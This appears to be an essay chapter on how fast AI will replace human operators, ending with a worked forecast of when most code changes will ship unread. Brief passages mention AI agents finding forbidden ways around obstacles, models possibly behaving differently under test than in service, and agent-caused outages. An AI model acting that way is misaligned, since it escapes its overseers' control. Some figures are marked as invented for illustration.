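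Developers sometimes find problems serious enough to delay a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Improving trains and elevators nearly always made them easier to run without an operator, but a better AI agent may be harder to leave unsupervised because it can find more ways around an obstacle, including ways its owner would have forbidden.

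OpenAI found the problem before release and auto mode stopped Anthropic's three incidents, which is evidence that testing and automatic checks work, at least on the failures they caught. However, statistics such as the rule of three assume that a machine behaves the same way in tests as it does in service. That assumption is safe for a brake but much less safe for a model capable of deception, and no number of clean test results can fully make up for that. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

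### How fast adoption will go

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations, which moves only as fast as institutions change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners redesigned the whole building and the work in it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

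Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against counting users instead of use. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The warning still holds, but the figure is out of date for at least some workers. Anthropic says Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals and power grids and weakest for programming, where half of the barriers they describe hardly exist.

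Others expect full automation within a few years, mostly because they think AI will soon do AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, whose criticism of the phrase "outside view" appeared earlier, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which better AI makes AI research more efficient, which produces still better AI, until years of progress fit into months. The loop would not need more chips or much new data. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably be powerful, and that weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data will disappear along the way. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give it a high probability.

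Kokotajlo also contributed to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in which the contributors moved their forecasts earlier. The table adds the forecasts from the debate between Cotra and Lee about AI that could sustain itself without people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had changed his mind two weeks earlier (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

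| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose a team of only AI researchers over the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
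| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Cotra | AI that can keep itself going and grow with no people | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | The same | Median of 50 years |

Much of the spread arises because the forecasts are about different events. The first row covers a few thousand jobs at companies that make their own tools and need hardly anyone's permission to use them. The last two rows include mines, power stations and chip factories. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals in 2030 even if Lifland and colleagues are right about AI laboratories in 2027. The two forecasts would conflict only if automated research then produced AI that could also overcome the delays caused by slow institutions and physical work.

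The evidence behind the earliest dates is hard to check. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8) and that AI probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders who move their forecasts by a year or more because of it are relying on evidence they cannot read.

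OpenAI has also set itself dates. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it says that it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" on time, by its own measurements, and is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. Carmakers, by contrast, usually missed the dates they set for their own driverless cars. But both of OpenAI's goals describe a system working under human supervision. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a model.

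Even Patel, who now expects very rapid progress, thinks it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. An employee is much better at a job after six months than on the first day, and operators in the earlier cases learned much of what they knew from that kind of experience.

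For physical work, the transport analogies still apply. Six years ago, Lee saw Starship's small delivery robots at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no obvious breakthrough to get there. Lee suspects the causes are repairs, reliability and thin profits. Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could quickly make existing machines useful.

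Whether Cotra or Lee is right depends heavily on how many robots are needed. Cotra talks of millions, while Lee has 100 million or a billion in mind. If factories built 10,000 useful humanoid robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 5 million after nine years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Neither number helps predict when the first useful robot will arrive, and most of the delay with elevators and self-driving cars came in reaching that stage.

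Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, at any point in history so far, removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would have cut its output by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve. This reference class is unusually large and has no exceptions.

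Although the transport record is good evidence against a forecast that machines will soon need nobody, it concerns the last person to leave rather than most operators, so it is almost no evidence against a forecast that one person will soon look after a hundred machines. A metro with no staff at all would soon stop, but Lille's trains have run without drivers since 1983. A sector could shed 99% of its workers and still produce nothing if the remaining 1% left.

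Cotra does not take it as a reason to expect slow change. She uses it to define three milestones. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, and expects parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. We might not notice adequacy when it comes, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely keep it going.

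### When a rule requires a person

A law or treaty can require a human operator even when a machine could do the job at lower cost. European law, for example, requires two pilots in an airliner. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so it would be easy to abandon. If the two countries made it a binding treaty, a forecast based on what the machines can do would be wrong about military systems for as long as the treaty lasted.

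Such a rule guarantees that a person is present, but not that the person pays attention. Late in a long session, Anthropic's testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands they saw.

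## A worked forecast: code released without human review

At most software companies, a programmer submits each code change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before the change joins the main code and goes live. AI agents now write many of these changes, and at a few companies AI approves them too. When will at least half of the code changes at large software companies reach users without any person having read them?

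The forecast takes eight steps. Every similarity score is the author's judgement, and figures marked "illustrative" are invented.

### Step 1: Fix the event and both dates

A large company here means one with at least 1,000 programmers, and each change counts once, whatever its size. "Any person" includes the programmer who instructed the agent. A change that someone reads only after release counts as unread. The event happens in the first quarter in which the median large company releases most of its changes unread.

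The forecast measures time from April 2026, when Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, described an agent at the web-hosting company Vercel that reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests in one repository. Stark dates the first approval by a similar bot, at the software company Ona, to 13 March, but a person there still clicks the merge button. Starting in September would be too late. GitHub announced that month, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that an AI approval could count towards the number of approvals a company requires, a setting that is off by default.

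AI-written code has become common much faster than code reviewed only by AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers then review that code. Jellyfish, which analyses data from more than 1,300 companies, found in August 2026 that agents open 48% of pull requests at the top adopters. But AI was the only reviewer for just 0.7% of merged changes at the median company, and for 3.5% or more at the leaders. The share is much higher at some smaller companies. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports over 19%, and Customer.io's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports over 60%.

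Figures for public code on GitHub depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) finds that 56% of 268 merged agent changes had no human reviewer other than the author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) finds that the share of agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for changes written by people. It also finds that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40% of agent changes. Not counting that developer as a reviewer would bring the 14% figure much closer to Amplifying's 56%.

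None of these figures measures the event exactly, because there is little record of whether anyone read the code. At Vercel, people had approved over half of the earlier pull requests without a comment, and some of those reviewers had probably not read the code. A change with no reviewer may also have been checked carefully by its author. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the share of people using the coding tool Cursor who let agents save changes without a manual check rose from about 10% to about 40% in a month. If authors at Vercel skipped their own check 40% of the time, independently of whether a colleague looked, only 0.58 × 0.40 = 23% of changes would go live unread.

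### Step 2: List what the reviewer does

Agarwal and colleagues point out that review also spreads knowledge, trains newcomers and gives the company control over what it releases. Companies have replaced some of these functions better than others.

| Reviewer's job | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| Catching mistakes | Tests, AI reviewers and quick reversal |
| Agreeing on the design | Little so far; people still discuss larger changes |
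| Spreading knowledge of the code | Voluntary reviews |
| Answering for the change | The author or the company |

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a replacement. Meta's system first excludes certain code, including code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the change and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. For changes written by people, the system may postpone human review until after release or, under stricter conditions, waive it. The system has released more than 331,000 changes.

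Those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. Much of that gap must come from selection, because Meta's system takes only changes with low risk scores. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be (60 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, regardless of who reviewed them. The system's record therefore does not show what would happen if people stopped reviewing the risky changes.

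Vercel's comparison is fairer because both groups contained only low-risk changes. Engineers reversed none of the 671 changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. But authors could still request a review, so the groups may have differed. The only reversal linked to an incident involved a change that the AI had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, first wonders how anyone could know that unread code is correct, then concedes that human reading was never a complete safeguard. But there are warning signs. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Amazon's retail division had a jump in outages caused by its own AI agents and now requires a senior engineer to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. *AI Code Security Gaps Put 44% of Teams at Risk* (Chen, 2026) describes a survey in which 81%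 of software teams had merged AI-written code that they did not fully understand, and such code had contributed to incidents at 44% of organisations.

Neither report separates out code that nobody read. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, also warns against blaming AI for every outage, since the large Amazon cloud failure of October 2025 came from a fault in automated network management. More changes bring more incidents in any case. At the software company Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion, according to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*.

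### Step 3: List the candidate cases

A machine is included if it has run in ordinary service without an operator and either the halfway date or the length of the wait so far is known. Office elevators, Bell's telephone exchanges, metros and self-driving cars qualify, but airliners do not because none has flown a whole trip unattended. Lighthouses and trading floors have no known halfway date.

The rule also admits a case from software itself, the requirement that a person approve each action an AI agent takes. Anthropic made automatic approval the default for most new Claude Code sessions in August 2026. The lag was roughly a year, but this figure is only illustrative because it is unclear when users could first safely leave the agent alone.

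### Step 4: Rate each case for similarity

| Case | Wait | Operator removed? | Similarity | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office elevators | 17 years | Yes | 0.2 | Owners could decide for themselves but had to buy equipment |
| Telephone exchanges | 17 years | Yes | 0.4 | A large company had to reorganise other work |
| Metros | 43 years | Not yet | 0.1 | Trains, tunnels and platforms last for decades |
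| Self-driving cars | 6 years | Not yet | 0.3 | Software with rare, serious failures, but also permits |
| Approving an agent's actions | About 1 year | Yes, for most new sessions | 0.8 | The same programmers and tools |

The 0.8 is the easiest score to dispute. Approving a command is a small interruption for one user, while approving a code change commits a company to something its customers will use. Anthropic also left automatic approval optional for its large business customers, the companies this forecast is about.

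### Step 5: Compute the weighted lag, twice

As with the ferry, the mean lag is the weighted years of waiting divided by the weighted number of removals:

(0.2 × 17 + 0.4 × 17 + 0.1 × 43 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 17.1 ÷ 1.4 = 12.2 years

Under a constant yearly rate, the median wait is 12.2 × 0.693 = 8.5 years. Because the rate is constant, we count the 8.5 years from December 2026, which puts the median date in mid-2035.

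The second calculation uses the same cases and scores but measures each wait in product generations. Claude Opus 4.7 was the leading coding model in spring 2026, according to Gergely. Jellyfish shows programmers moving to Opus 5 in July, and Cursor lists Opus 5.5 in November, so a model generation lasts about four months. The other lifetimes in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Length of a generation | Wait in generations |
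|---|---|---|
| Office elevators | 25 years | 0.68 |
| Telephone exchanges | 25 years | 0.68 |
| Metros | 40 years | 1.08 |
| Self-driving cars | 15 years | 0.40 |
| Approving an agent's actions | 4 months | 3 |

(0.2 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 1.08 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 3) ÷ 1.4 = 2.17 generations

At four months each, the mean is 8.7 months and the median is 6 months, which puts the median in June 2027. The two medians differ by a factor of 17, although the cases, scores and formula are the same.

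It is very hard to believe that AI will be the only reviewer for half of changes by June 2027. If the share is 0.7%, the odds that a change is reviewed only by AI are about 1 to 142. Reaching even odds would take just over seven doublings, or one every six weeks between August 2026 and June 2027.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI might handle most or all of software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. His prediction is about what AI will be able to do. Even if it comes true, companies could keep having people review the code for years afterward.

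### Step 6: Adjust for known differences

Measuring a lag in generations makes sense for the part that comes from replacing equipment. But law, liability and trust also delay removal, and a new model may not shorten those delays.

Audits usually happen once a year, however often the model changes. Phamous and colleagues argue that compliance rules require a consistent process that auditors can check, but not necessarily a human reviewer. They say that Vercel has kept its certification under SOC 2, a common security standard. If they are right, the law is a weaker barrier than many companies assume. Meta nonetheless keeps its system away from code covered by Sarbanes–Oxley. A company that wants to lift such a restriction has to persuade its lawyers and auditors, who will want to see how other companies' audits went.

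Liability is slow for a similar reason. Contracts with customers can run for years, and a court may take even longer to decide who pays for a fault in code that nobody reviewed. LeadDev quotes a senior engineering leader at Microsoft who thinks accountability has to stay with humans. Managers can take responsibility for code that nobody has read, but many will be reluctant to do so.

Trust can grow faster in code than on railways because there are so many more changes to learn from. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one change in 100,000 causes a disaster (an illustrative threshold) takes 300,000 changes without a disaster. Meta's system has reviewed up to 25,000 changes a day and releases about 60% of them. At that pace, it would need about three weeks. Vercel's repository, with about 230 unreviewed merges a week, would need 25 years.

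Each model also has little time to build up a record. If a disaster happens on average once every two years, also an illustrative rate, the chance of one during a given model's four months is only about 15%, so most models would be retired without a disaster.

To combine the two clocks, let f be the share of the lag that shrinks with the product's lifetime:

median wait = (1 − f) × 8.5 years + f × 0.5 years

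With f at one half, which is the author's judgement, the wait is 4.5 years. Adding another year seems reasonable because the event also requires that the change's own author has not read it, and the published figures mostly concern reviewers. That gives mid-2032.

The forecast doesn't need to allow extra time for risky changes, because the event requires only half of all changes to skip human review. At Vercel, low-risk changes alone would meet that threshold. Companies also have a strong reason to move quickly, because reviewers have more code to read. At Meta, the average change has roughly doubled in length over a year and each developer submits 51% more changes, so there is about three times as much code to review per developer.

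### Step 7: Give a range

The central estimate is 2032, with an 80% range from 2028 to 2042. The range comes from the same constant-rate formula, using the combined mean wait of 6.5 years. This gives a 10% chance of removal within 0.7 years and a 90% chance within 14.9 years, and the extra year is added to both.

These dates assume that companies remain free to stop reading the code. The author puts a 15% chance on laws, insurers or customers requiring a human reader indefinitely, which lowers the overall chance by mid-2032 from 50% to about 43%.

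The next table shows how the median wait changes, before any adjustment, when one choice changes at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Calendar years | Product generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 years | 6.0 months |
| Drop elevators | 7.9 years | 6.7 months |
| Drop telephone exchanges | 7.1 years | 7.7 months |
| Drop metros | 6.3 years | 5.8 months |
| Drop self-driving cars | 7.6 years | 5.8 months |
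| Drop agent approvals | 18.8 years | 2.9 months |
| Give every case the same score | 19.4 years | 5.4 months |
| Raise metros from 0.1 to 0.5 | 17.0 years | 6.9 months |
| Add airliners as a 61-year unfinished case at 0.2 | 14.5 years | 7.0 months |
| Treat agent approvals as unfinished | 19.8 years | 14.0 months |

(The airliner row assumes an illustrative lifetime of 25 years per aircraft.)

The choice of clock affects the forecast far more than any score does. Switching clocks moves the calendar answer by a factor of 17, while no change in the table moves it by more than a factor of 2.4. Lowering f from one half to a quarter would move the central estimate to 2034, and raising it to three-quarters would move it to 2030.

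The agent approvals case affects the forecast most. Dropping it more than doubles the wait in calendar years but halves it in generations, because its lag is the shortest of the five in years and the longest in generations. Its invented lag of one year has little effect on the calendar forecast, since doubling it adds only about five months to the median. Whether the case counts as finished matters much more. A forecaster who thinks the large business customers have yet to decide could reasonably count it as unfinished, and would then expect to wait about 20 calendar years.

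Dropping elevators, the case people cite most, shortens the calendar wait by about seven months.

### Step 8: Name what would change the forecast

Jellyfish's median is the easiest figure to watch. For the share to reach one half by mid-2032, its odds would have to double about every ten months, which would put it at about 2% at the end of 2027. A share above 5% by then would suggest that the forecast date is too late, and a share below 1% would suggest that it is too early. The figure includes smaller companies, so a median for large companies alone would be better.

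Defaults also matter, because if GitHub switched AI approval on for everyone, companies would have to decide to keep a human reviewer rather than to remove one. If Meta let its system approve financial-reporting code, f would probably be higher than one half. A serious failure in code that nobody had read would suggest a lower f, especially if other companies copied Amazon's rule.

The most useful new evidence would come from an experiment in which a large company takes code changes that its AI classifies as safe, randomly chooses which ones a person also reviews, and counts the failures in each group. Extending the experiment to riskier changes, with a quick way to reverse them, would show how much human reviewers still catch.
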